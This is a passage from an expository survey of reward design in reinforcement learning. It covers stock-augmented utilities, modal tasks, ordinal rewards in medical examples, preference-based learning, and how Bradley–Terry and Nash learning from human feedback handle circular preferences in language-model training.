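Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this number the stock. After each reward r, the agent replaces its stock c with (c + r)/γ. Without discounting, the stock is just the starting stock plus all the rewards so far. Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples. It starts with a stock of −3 and adds 1 for each apple, and the designer values a final stock of c at f(c) = −|c|. To turn this into a reward, the designer pays the change in f at each step:

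f(new stock) − f(old stock).

Each of the first three apples earns 1, and a fourth earns −1. This is the change-in-utility reward that Bowling and colleagues derived from the four classical axioms, except that the agent has to remember only one number instead of the whole history. A trained agent can also pursue different targets without retraining. For example, a starting stock of −2 makes it collect two apples. In a test on the video game Pong, a single agent could aim for a range of final scores.

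With discounting, the stock is enough only if f has a particular form. For some α between 0 and 1, it must satisfy

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every c. The function −|c| passes this test with α = γ. An exponential utility fails it, because the same stock can call for different choices early and late. An agent with that utility would have to remember the elapsed discount as well.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that no reward on the enlarged state is equivalent to an objective that is not an expected utility. This rules out an exact reward for a variance penalty. But the variance is the smallest expected squared distance from any fixed number, so for a total G,

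mean − λ × variance = the maximum over c of E[G − λ(G − c)²].

For each fixed c, the expression on the right is an expected utility. In the example with two rewards and λ = 3, the correct value of c is 1. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 are then worth −3, 1 and −1, so an agent that remembers its first reward will choose the opposite for its second, to get a total of 1. The correct value of c is the mean total under the best policy, so it changes with the environment. A reward built this way can be policy-faithful in one known environment but not lottery-faithful.

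Ávila Pires and colleagues use a similar method for conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. They search over starting stocks, and for each one the agent maximizes an ordinary expected utility. They also describe a planning method that tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. In tasks of limited length without discounting, this method can handle at least one goal that no reward on the enlarged state can express, which is to treat every policy with any chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable.

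### Being able to go back

A single numerical reward cannot express some instructions, even with unlimited memory of the past. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must keep the option of returning but does not have to use it. They call such tasks modal, a term from philosophy for statements about what is possible or necessary.

Suppose a hospital robot can wait in a corridor or in a storeroom, where it would be more useful. The storeroom door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another. The designer wants the robot to wait in the storeroom in the first building and in the corridor in the second. But if the robot enters the storeroom and never tries the door, its history is the same in both buildings. Any reward that depends only on the history, however much of it the robot remembers, therefore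 gives each waiting policy the same return in both buildings. It ranks the two policies the same way in both, so its ranking is wrong in at least one building.

The difficulty resembles the counterexample with the state that the agent never visits. In both cases the designer cares about something that doesn't happen, and a preference over histories can't express that concern.

Skalse and Abate study modal tasks, in which the reward can depend on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal task. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on the transition probabilities. They consider the first result unhelpful because the designer would have to work out every state from which the agent can return,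 which is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

The labor is manageable if the designer has a map, since a computer can search backward from the entrance for all the places that lead to it. The knowledge is harder to get. An ordinary reward would also work if the robot could see whether the door had a handle on the inside, because the state would then distinguish the two buildings. But the designer would need to know in advance that handles matter, and to list everything else that might trap the robot.

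Modal tasks are useful when a designer does not fully trust a simulation. An agent that learns only to avoid unsafe states may walk right beside them, which is dangerous if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. A more robust agent would also avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. Skalse and Abate also connect modal tasks to research on side effects, where the goal is to prevent agents from making needless changes that they cannot undo.

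When actions have uncertain results, the designer has to make the instruction more exact by deciding, for example, whether a robot with a 90% chance of returning is "able" to return. One option is to reward the robot according to the highest probability of return that any policy could achieve from its current state. The robot could estimate that probability by learning a second policy whose only goal is to get back to the start. But without other information about the doors, it has to go through some of them to find out which ones lock.

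## Patient outcomes graded but not measured: ordinal rewards

Suppose doctors grade the outcome of each treatment as bad, fair or good. Treatment A always has a fair outcome, and treatment B has a bad or a good one with equal probability. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent needs numerical rewards, so the designer has to convert the grades. If the rewards for bad, fair and good are 0, 1 and 3, A has an expected reward of 1 and B has 1.5, so the agent chooses B. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, A has an expected reward of 2 and B still has 1.5, so the agent chooses A.

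Both scales put the grades in the right order, so both are outcome-faithful. If bad gets a reward of 0 and good gets 1, A is better whenever fair gets more than 1/2, but the grades do not determine whether it should. A suitable scalar reward may well exist, but the designer does not know which one it is.

### The price of a death

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, used reinforcement learning to look for better cancer treatments and tested their method on simulated patients. They applied Q-learning to a set of patient histories so that the agent could account for each treatment's delayed effects. The reward for a patient's death was −60.

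Wirth, Akrour and colleagues use this problem as their example of an arbitrary penalty in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). If a cure earned 15, for example, four cures would offset one death with a penalty of −60, but it would take forty with a penalty of −600.

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) argue in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* that no number of cured patients should compensate for a death. This objection applies to every finite penalty for death, and a ranked list of rewards avoids it by putting survival first. But a ranked list doesn't help doctors who have only graded the outcomes and would accept some risk of a bad one for a good enough chance of a good one.

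### Counting grades

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) defines a model with the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but each reward is a grade from a finite ranked scale. Because grades can't be added, the value of a history is a list of how often each grade occurs, with later occurrences discounted as usual. The value of a policy is the list of expected counts. In the opening example, with the grades ordered bad, fair, good, the value of A is (0, 1, 0) and the value of B is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

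These lists are vector rewards. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective* (2017) shows that if utilities add up over time and the agent maximizes their expected total, a problem with unknown reward values becomes a problem with several objectives. Each grade is one objective, weighted by its unknown score.

One of Weng's examples, put here in medical terms, shows how the choice of scores can change which treatment ranks higher over a longer task. A mild drug always gives the patient a fair month. A strong drug gives a good month, but half the time the patient then needs a month of recovery, which counts as bad. With a discount factor of 0.5, always using the mild drug yields a discounted count of 2 fair months, while always using the strong drug yields 1.6 good months and 0.4 bad ones. If bad, fair and good months earn 0, 1 and 2, the strong drug scores 3.2 and the mild drug 2. If they earn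 0, 9 and 10, the mild drug scores 18 and the strong drug 16. The two drugs score equally when the value of a fair month is four fifths of the way from bad to good.

With only two grades, the designer usually doesn't need to choose the scores carefully. Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that the designer can always assign 0 to the worst grade and 1 to the best, because the unit and zero point of the rewards do not affect the ranking of policies. Only the grades in between need carefully chosen scores.

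Weng notes an exception for tasks that can end early, which matters in medicine. Suppose the agent receives a grade for each month the patient lives. If a bad month earns 0 and a fair month earns 1, a longer life never lowers the total. But if they earn −1 and 0, the total is higher when a patient who faces several bad months dies sooner.

Expected counts, like average occupancies, do not capture some differences between histories. They are the same whether half the patients have only good months and half have only bad ones, or every patient has an even mixture. This problem does not arise if the doctors grade only the final outcome.

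### Dominance

The safest way to compare the outcomes of two policies is first-order stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every grade, it has at least as large a share of outcomes at that grade or better. Its expected score is then at least as high on every numerical scale that keeps the grades in order, so the designer does not need to choose a scale.

In this sense, A and B both dominate a treatment C that gives bad and fair outcomes with equal probability. But neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to give an outcome that is at least fair (100% against 50%) and B is more likely to give a good one (50% against 0%).

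A planner using this criterion can still work backward from the end of the task. If one policy dominates another, adding the same earlier grades or the same chance of another future to both doesn't change that, so the planner can discard dominated policies at every step. But it must keep all the others, and Weng warns that there are usually too many.

Lexicographic comparison removes the ties, but the result depends on which grade is compared first. An agent that first maximizes the number of good outcomes chooses B, and one that first minimizes the number of bad outcomes chooses A. Weng rejects the first rule because a single outcome with the best grade would outweigh a hundred with the second best.

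### A reference treatment

Weng proposes comparing every policy with a fixed reference, such as the treatment a hospital already uses. A policy's value is the probability that a random outcome of that policy is at least as good as a random outcome of the reference.

Suppose the hospital's current treatment gives 20% bad, 60% fair and 20% good outcomes. Treatment A always gives a fair outcome, which is at least as good as the current treatment's 80% of the time, so A scores 0.8. Treatment B gives a bad outcome half the time and a good one half the time. A bad outcome is at least as good as the current treatment's 20% of the time and a good one always is, so B scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The hospital should choose A. If the current treatment instead gives 20% bad, 30% fair and 50% good outcomes, A scores 0.5 and B still scores 0.6, so the hospital should choose B.

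This is equivalent to a scalar reward in which each grade earns the share of reference outcomes that are no better than it, so ordinary dynamic programming works. Weng also proves that assigning numbers to grades can reproduce any preferences between lists of counts that meet three conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive, adding the same grade to both lists must never change a comparison, and a small advantage repeated often enough must outweigh any fixed disadvantage. The usual practice of spacing scores evenly corresponds to a reference treatment that gives every grade equally often.

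A reference treatment gives the numbers a clear meaning, but they may not be the right numbers. With three grades, A scores higher than B whenever the reference gives more fair outcomes than good ones. If the hospital adopts a better standard treatment, its choice between A and B can reverse, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a bad outcome is. The scores also depend on how ties are counted. If a tie counts as half a win, A and B both score 0.5 against the first reference.

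### Quantiles

A quantile requires no numbers for the grades. The designer chooses a fraction τ, and a policy's value is the grade at which its outcomes, listed from worst to best, reach that fraction. This is the median when τ = 0.5, and the grade the policy meets or exceeds at least 95% of the time when τ = 0.05.

Every quantile of A is fair. The τ-quantile of B is bad if τ is below 0.5 and good if τ is above 0.5. A cautious designer who picks τ = 0.4 chooses A, and a bolder one who picks τ = 0.6 chooses B. At τ = 0.5, B has two medians, bad and good, and the designer needs another rule to choose between them.

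Quantiles ignore much of the distribution of outcomes. For example, a treatment with 51% good and 49% bad outcomes has the same median as one that always has a good outcome. Quantiles also conflict with step-by-step planning. Weng shows this with an example that could describe a patient who may suffer a setback before treatment begins. After the setback, outcomes are 60% bad and 40% fair.

| Plan | Bad | Fair | Good | Median |
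|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 48% | 0% | 52% | Good |
| Second treatment | 38% | 62% | 0% | Fair |
| Even chance of first treatment or setback | 54% | 20% | 26% | Bad |
| Even chance of second treatment or setback | 49% | 51% | 0% | Fair |

Once the patient has avoided the setback, the first treatment has the better median, but judged from the start, a plan to use the second treatment is better. This violates independence, so a planner cannot find the best overall policy by combining the best policies for each later state.

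For a known starting state, however, Weng proves that some policy with one fixed action in each state achieves the best quantile. A series of linear programs can find such a policy. The first program minimizes the expected share of the worst grade, the second minimizes the combined share of the two worst grades, and so on. The best quantile is the first grade for which the minimum reaches τ. In *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) developed another algorithm for tasks of limited and unlimited length and tested it on random MDPs and data center control.

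### The chance of beating another treatment

The designer could also draw one outcome from each of two treatments and prefer the treatment that gives the better outcome more often. A and B then tie, since B's outcome beats A's when it is good and loses to it when it is bad. If B's chance of a good outcome rises to 52%, the designer prefers B.

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, apply this rule to patients who end up healthy, unchanged or dead. They argue that numerical rewards always imply some exchange rate between cures and deaths, and that an ordinal scale does not. But their rule also implies one. It prefers any treatment that cures more patients than it kills to no treatment, just as scores of 1 for healthy, 0 for unchanged and −1 for dead would. They acknowledge that it would accept a treatment that kills 49% of patients.

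When there are more than two options, pairwise winners can even form a cycle. Joppen and Fürnkranz avoid this by using the Borda score, which is an action's average chance of beating each of the other available actions, with a tie counting as half a win. The score produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on which other actions are available. If the only options are A and the version of B with a 52% chance of a good outcome, B scores higher, 0.52 to 0.48. If we add a treatment that always has a bad outcome, A's score becomes (0.48 + 1)/2 = 0.74 and B's becomes (0.52 + 0.76)/2 = 0.64, so the decision switches from B to A even though nobody would choose the added treatment.

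This rule is also unreliable for step-by-step planning. Suppose A or B follows an operation that fails half the time, and failure is a bad outcome. After a successful operation, B beats A 52% of the time, but before the operation, the plan that ends with A beats the plan that ends with B 55.5% of the time.

In the 1970s, Mitten described a form of dynamic programming in which a decision maker ranks outcomes without giving them numerical values. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* extended this to tasks without a fixed end and showed that gradual policy improvement still leads to better policies. However, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) points out that Mitten's version requires preferences between plans in every state. Three grades of patient outcome provide much less information than that.

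### Experiments with ordinal agents

Zap and colleagues adapted Q-learning to grades in 2019. For each action, their agent estimates a discounted count of each future grade instead of a single value. After each step, it moves these counts part of the way toward the grade it has just received plus the discounted counts for the next state. It treats the counts as probabilities and chooses the action with the highest average chance of leading to a better grade than another action would. In the deep learning version, a separate neural network predicts the counts for each action.

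They tested it on two standard control tasks, CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a jointed arm. They replaced the numerical rewards with their ranks and averaged the results over ten runs for Q-learning and five for the neural networks. On CartPole, ordinal Q-learning reached the maximum score sooner than the standard version. On Acrobot, it was slower at first, but both versions won about 30% of episodes after 10,000 episodes of training. With neural networks and 1,000 episodes of training, both versions won nearly every Acrobot episode. The ordinal networks took 13 hours to train on that task, compared with 6.5 for the standard ones.

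Zap and colleagues also ran the standard agent with rewards altered by subtracting the lowest one and dividing by 100, and its win rate on Acrobot fell to 60%. They present this as a sign of how much standard methods depend on carefully designed rewards. But the alteration keeps the relative distances between rewards, so the experiment tests sensitivity to their size and zero point, not to the spacing between grades. They also assume that the result of every action is certain, so their tasks do not involve a choice like the one between A and B.

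Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in an earlier version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, studied riskier games. Monte Carlo tree search simulates moves, averages the results, and runs more simulations of promising moves. In a platform game, its character may stand still at the edge of a gap because a few fatal jumps pull down the average for jumping. Joppen and Fürnkranz replaced the average with the Borda score, so their program jumps if jumping turns out better more often than not.

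They compared the ordinal version of tree search with five other programs on seven video games, with four limits on the number of simulated moves. For each game and limit, they tried 36 settings of every tree search program, played 40 games with each setting, and reported the best result. The ordinal version had an average rank of 1.9 among the six programs, compared with 3.1 for standard tree search. In Chase, where the agent hunts animals that can turn on it, the ordinal version won 87.5% of games at the highest limit and the standard version won 80%. In Boulderchase, where the agent digs for diamonds, the standard version won 75% of games and the ordinal version won 62.5%.

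The standard program needed numerical rewards, so Joppen and Fürnkranz put lost, unfinished and won positions in the bottom, middle and top thirds of a scale from 0 to 1. They say that better numbers would probably have improved the standard program's results. The comparison therefore shows that their rule suits these games better than one plausible scale does. Updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, but this did not put their rule at a disadvantage because they limited simulated moves rather than time.

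That computation grows with the number of distinct grades. Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, reduced it by merging grades into groups of roughly equal size. The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of results. When they added noise to the game scores, which creates many distinct grades, this version did better than standard tree search.

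The 2021 version of the tree search paper adds a medical test in which an agent chooses among four treatments 500 times. Wellbeing is scored from 0 for death to 1 for perfect wellbeing. Two treatments give survivors a score of 1, but one kills 20% of patients and the other kills 80%. The other two are safe and give scores of 0.6 and 0.7. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The first two methods use the exploration setting that produced the highest wellbeing, and the third uses the one that produced the fewest deaths.

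| Method | Average wellbeing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 0.780 | 80 |
| Highest chance of beating the others | 0.784 | 84 |
| Fewest deaths first | 0.698 | 2.4 |

The third method compares treatments on deaths alone, removes those that are significantly worse, and only then considers wellbeing. It is a ranked list of rewards with slack. Joppen and Fürnkranz say that no numerical score can model this goal, which is true of a strict priority in general. But in this test, scoring death below −0.5 would make the treatment with 20% deaths worth less than 0.7, so an ordinary agent would also learn to choose the best safe treatment. The test also shows that purely ordinal comparison does nothing by itself to prevent deaths.

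Later research has moved toward richer information than grades. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* uses preferences between probability distributions over whole histories. It also drops the assumption that the agent can see the full state, and identifies ordinal problems that cannot be restated as ordinary reinforcement learning. Like the ordinal agents, the 2025 planning method of Ávila Pires and colleagues tracks whole distributions, but they are distributions of numerical returns, so the method would still need a score for each grade.

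### Learning from comparisons between behaviors

Preference-based reinforcement learning also works without grades. In the basic version, the agent produces two trajectories, which are records of states and actions, and an expert says which is better. The agent then updates its policy and produces new trajectories for the expert to compare. An expert can also compare two states or two actions, but Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the easiest to judge because the expert can see the result. The agent then has to determine which actions led to that result.

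Grades can be turned into comparisons, but comparisons alone are not enough to determine which of a fixed set of grades each outcome deserves. Grades also require less feedback, because a new grade can be compared with every earlier one, whereas an agent that learns only from comparisons needs 45 of them to compare every pair of ten actions once. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes such an agent, which had an average rank of 4.3 in the tests on seven games.

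Patients also differ at the start of treatment, so a fair outcome may be very good for one patient and disappointing for another. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states.

Alexander proposed using comparisons to avoid the problems of real-valued rewards. Whether this works depends on what the agent learns from the comparisons, and Wirth and colleagues distinguish three approaches.

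The most direct approach is to learn a policy from an expert's preferences. One method keeps a set of candidate policies, asks the expert to compare pairs of trajectories from different candidates, and favors the candidates whose trajectories the expert prefers more often. It needs a great many comparisons because it cannot reuse them for new policies.

Another approach is to learn a model of the expert's preferences between actions. From a sample of states, the agent tries each action several times and collects comparisons of the results. It then trains a classifier for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state. The agent takes the action that is predicted to be better in the most pairs.

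The third approach fits a numerical utility to the comparisons, usually as a sum over steps, and then maximizes its expected value with ordinary reinforcement learning. The fit often includes a margin, so a comparison counts as an error unless the better trajectory scores at least 1 more than the worse one.

This third approach brings Alexander's problem back. In the example of the endlessly improving songs, the margin is the fixed gap that no real-valued measure can maintain. A designer can fit any finite number of comparisons, but has to keep raising the best song's score as more songs arrive. Without a margin, the problem of shrinking differences returns. A classifier that only predicts which of two songs is better does not need to score either one. So Alexander's proposal works for the first two approaches and fails for the third.

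The third approach also leaves the choice between A and B open. An expert who compares individual patients will say that good is better than fair and fair is better than bad. Scoring bad, fair and good as 0, 1 and 3 satisfies these comparisons with the required margin, but so does scoring them as 0, 2 and 3. Wirth and colleagues write that a scalar utility always exists if the expert can compare every pair of trajectories, and cite von Neumann and Morgenstern. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, and a utility fitted to comparisons of single trajectories may be only outcome-faithful.

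This matters beyond medicine because language models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this approach grew out of preference-based learning. Many of its methods fit a numerical reward to human comparisons.

The first two approaches avoid arbitrary scores, but when outcomes are uncertain, they rank one treatment above another if it gives the better outcome more often. They would therefore rank A and B equally, and would rank a treatment with 51% good outcomes and 49% deaths above one that always gives a fair outcome.

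To settle the choice between A and B, the designer has to ask the expert about risk. Suppose each treatment is given to a hundred patients. A produces a hundred fair outcomes, while B produces fifty good and fifty bad ones. The designer can vary B's results until the expert judges the two treatments equally good, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If this happens at seventy good outcomes and thirty bad ones, a fair outcome is worth 0.7 on a scale where a bad outcome is 0 and a good one is 1. A is then better than the original B, which averages 0.5.

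## Policies that beat each other in a circle, and outcomes that cannot be compared

An agent that learns only from comparisons does not need scores, but the comparisons may not add up to a ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three policies, which we can call X, Y and Z. Each leads to one of three grades with equal probability, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

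- X leads to 2, 4 or 9.
- Y leads to 1, 6 or 8.
- Z leads to 3, 5 or 7.

Drawing one grade from X and one from Y gives nine equally likely pairs. X's 9 beats all three of Y's grades, and its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1, so X beats Y with probability 5/9. Y beats Z and Z beats X with the same probability. A designer who prefers whichever policy wins more often therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

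These preferences violate transitivity, so neither infinite numbers nor ranked lists can represent them. Both kinds of value are ordered, so if X has a higher value than Y, and Y than Z, then X has a higher value than Z.

### What the Bradley–Terry model does with a circle

Developers who train language models from human comparisons often fit a score to each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option A a score r(A) and assumes that

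P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The odds of winning then depend only on the difference between the two scores, much as in chess ratings. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model implies that A beats C at 4 to 1.

In the example, X beats Y and Y beats Z at odds of 5 to 4, so the model would have to predict that X beats Z at 25 to 16, but X loses to Z at 4 to 5. Since no scores fit, the designer has to use the ones that make the observed results most likely. Munos and colleagues prove that these scores reproduce each option's overall share of wins against the options in the data. If the three policies appear equally often, X wins 5/9 of the time against Y, 4/9 against Z and half the time against another draw from X, which averages to 1/2. Y and Z also average 1/2, so all three policies get the same score and the fitted model predicts even odds for every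 comparison.

This may not be a mistake, because each policy's grades average 5, and a designer who considers the grades evenly spaced should be indifferent between the three policies. Unbalanced data cause a more serious problem. Suppose X makes up half of the sample, and Y and Z a quarter each. X's share of wins is still 50%, but Y's falls to 48.6% and Z's rises to 51.4%, because Z does well against X, the most common policy. Z now has the highest score, so an agent that maximizes the fitted reward will always choose it, even though Y still beats Z. If Y were the most common policy instead, the agent would choose X. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores depend on the sample whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly. A model that takes two options and predicts the winner avoids this problem with enough data.

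### Sensible people and circular majorities

Circles can arise even if everyone involved has a consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues show this with the same nine numbers, which now stand for the scores that three people give to three answers:

| Person | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | Z, X, Y |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 5 | Y, Z, X |
| Third | 9 | 8 | 7 | X, Y, Z |

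Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after an 18th-century French mathematician who studied voting.

Bowling and colleagues write that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". The usual argument is that anyone with such preferences is easy to exploit. An agent that has X and prefers Z to X, Y to Z, and X to Y should be willing to pay a cent to exchange X for Z, another to exchange Z for Y, and a third to exchange Y for X. It ends up with X again and is three cents poorer.

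Circular majorities do not refute the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, because it concerns the preferences of an agent or its designer, and a majority is not an agent. Each person in the table has a coherent goal, and none of them would agree to all three exchanges. But developers who fit one reward to the comparisons of many people treat those comparisons as if they came from a single coherent goal. To get such a goal, they have to judge how much one person's preference should count against another's, which majorities do not determine. For example, if the scores in the table measured everyone's utility on a common scale, each answer would total 15, and the three answers would be equally good.

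### A mixture that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues propose a solution that needs no scores. Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that an outcome of policy π wins against an outcome of policy π′. The agent should choose the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is a game in which two players each submit a policy and try to win the comparison. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy, possibly a mixture of others, wins at least half the time against every other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, and Kaufmann and colleagues also call it a von Neumann winner.

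To find it in the example, suppose the agent picks X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. A rival that always uses X wins with probability 5/9 against Y and 4/9 against Z, which are 1/18 above and below one half. The three pure policies therefore beat the mixture with these probabilities:

- X wins with probability 1/2 + (y − z)/18.
- Y wins with probability 1/2 + (z − x)/18.
- Z wins with probability 1/2 + (x − y)/18.

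For none of these to exceed 1/2, we need y ≤ z, z ≤ x and x ≤ y, so all three probabilities must be 1/3. Under the equal Bradley–Terry scores, this mixture is optimal, but so is always choosing X, even though Z beats X.

In another example from the same paper, three groups of users compare answers A, B and C, and each group cares about only one pair. Group 1 prefers B to A, group 2 prefers A to C, and group 3 prefers C to B. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of users, A gets the highest fitted reward, so a model that maximizes the reward always gives A. If group 1 grows to 35% and the others shrink to 32.5% each, the model always gives B. The equilibrium hardly changes, with the probabilities of A, B and C moving from 34%, 34% and 32% to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%.

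Munos and colleagues believe that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences. It is certainly more stable, but it picks each user's answer at random rather than to suit that user. A model that can tell which group a user belongs to can do better by using that information.

The two methods can also disagree when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, with scores of 0 for a weak answer, log 2 for a middling one and log 9 for a strong one. An unconstrained model should always give the strong answer. But developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its initial behavior, and this might keep the weak answer twice as common as the strong one. The model could then give the weak answer two thirds of the time and the strong one the rest, which scores 0.73 on average, or it could always give the middling answer, which scores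 0.69. The mixture has the higher reward, but the middling answer beats it in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

### Training language models without a single score

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers first train a preference model to predict, given a prompt and two answers, the probability that a person would prefer the first to the second. The language model then writes an answer, and an opponent writes another. The language model's reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer its answer, minus a penalty for moving away from its initial behavior. In the main version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one.

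The agent therefore still receives a single number for each answer, but that number changes with the opponent. The rewards for convex goals changed in a similar way. Munos and colleagues prove that if the policy is simple enough to store as a table, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with penalties, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. For many other methods, this is guaranteed only for the average of all past policies, which takes a lot of memory to store for a large language model.

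Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They started every model from the same initial model and varied how much weight that initial model had in the training opponent. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, compared the summaries in pairs. The best version, which gave the initial model a weight of one eighth, won 98.2% of comparisons with the initial model, 59.2% with a version trained purely against itself, and 59.8% with a model trained with an ordinary fitted reward. A version trained only against the initial model won 14.8% of comparisons with the reward-trained model. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one approach is superior, because the result also depends on the quality of the reward model and the preference model.

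Later work has made the approach more practical, but there is still little evidence that circles matter. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method, on two small models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o rated them alongside its own answer, and the model learned from pairs with very different ratings. Length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These are single runs, and GPT-4o was also the final judge, so the scores may be biased toward models trained on its ratings.

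Tsai and colleagues also note that the exact method's theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical one. More simply, the gains provide little evidence about circles because GPT-4o gave each answer a numerical rating, and numbers cannot beat each other in a circle.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged. For each prompt, their method samples 64 answers, compares all 2,016 pairs with a preference model, and solves a linear program for the equilibrium mixture. They tested it on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, using another language model to compare the results with reference answers. The win rate rose from 62.9% for a single answer from the original model to 73.5% with their method on summaries, and from 44.1% to 68.8% and 23.9% to 48.8% on two sets of more general requests. Much of the gain could come from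 having 64 answers to choose from, which would also help a method that scored each answer separately.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that any method that gives up the scalar reward does worse when the original model rarely produces some of the possible answers. With general preferences, the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to a measure of this rarity, while with a scalar reward it grows only with the square root of a similar measure.

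*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its preference model adds an ordinary difference in scores to a circular part that scores cannot express. For X, Y and Z, the scores would be equal, and the circular part would be log(5/4), or about 0.22, for each policy against the one it beats. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combined model improved only slightly on the Bradley–Terry model, by 1.23% in the example the paper highlights. It did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers, which a model can handle without representing circular preferences.

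One successor, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has each policy compete against a population of opponents. Another, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), applies the two-player version to image generators.

### How common circles are

Theory suggests that circles should be common when there are many answers to rank. If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a circular majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of at least one circle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds both for completely random rankings and for a model in which some answers tend to be more popular than others.

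But a circle among thousands of answers does little harm if one answer beats all the rest. The summarization results of Munos and colleagues seem to contain such a circle. The reward-trained model beat the self-trained one in 51.1% of comparisons. The self-trained model beat a third one, which averaged its past versions, in 51.2%, and the third model beat the reward-trained one in 51.0%. Margins this small could easily be noise. Even if the circle is real, it does not affect the choice of the best model, because the best version of Nash-MD beat all thirteen others.

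Individuals can also have circular preferences, especially when they compare options on several criteria. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them gave circular answers. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), another successor to Nash learning, cites May's work as a reason not to assume transitivity.

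*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and a subject counted if any three measures produced a circle among any three models. This shows that circles are easy to find when criteria conflict, but not how often they occur in human judgments. Language models' own choices can also be circular, which matters for training because developers increasingly use these models as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some of these circles as a mixture of several consistent rankings, like the table of three people.

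No published study seems to have measured how often circles occur in the human comparisons that developers use to train language models, so it is hard to know how much it matters that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them.

### When neither outcome is better

A goal can also leave two outcomes unranked. Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman who lives alone. In one week, it goes everywhere with her, and she does not fall but has little privacy. In another, she goes out alone and has one minor fall. The designer may be unable to say that either week is better.

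A designer who cannot rank the guarded week against the free week may not be indifferent between them. Suppose the robot also makes slightly better breakfasts in the guarded week. This improved week is better than the plain guarded week, so if the guarded and free weeks were equally good, it would have to be better than the free week too. But a slightly better breakfast hardly settles a choice between safety and independence, and the designer may still be unable to rank the improved week against the free one. In that case, the designer was not indifferent between the original two weeks. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

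The argument has a weakness, because not knowing how two outcomes rank can look the same as their having no ranking. If you lift two suitcases and cannot tell which is heavier, adding a sock to one will not help, but their weights still have a definite order. The robot's designer might likewise be unsure about a ranking that exists. This is a good explanation when more information, such as how serious the fall was, would settle the matter, but it is less convincing if the designer already knows every detail of both weeks.

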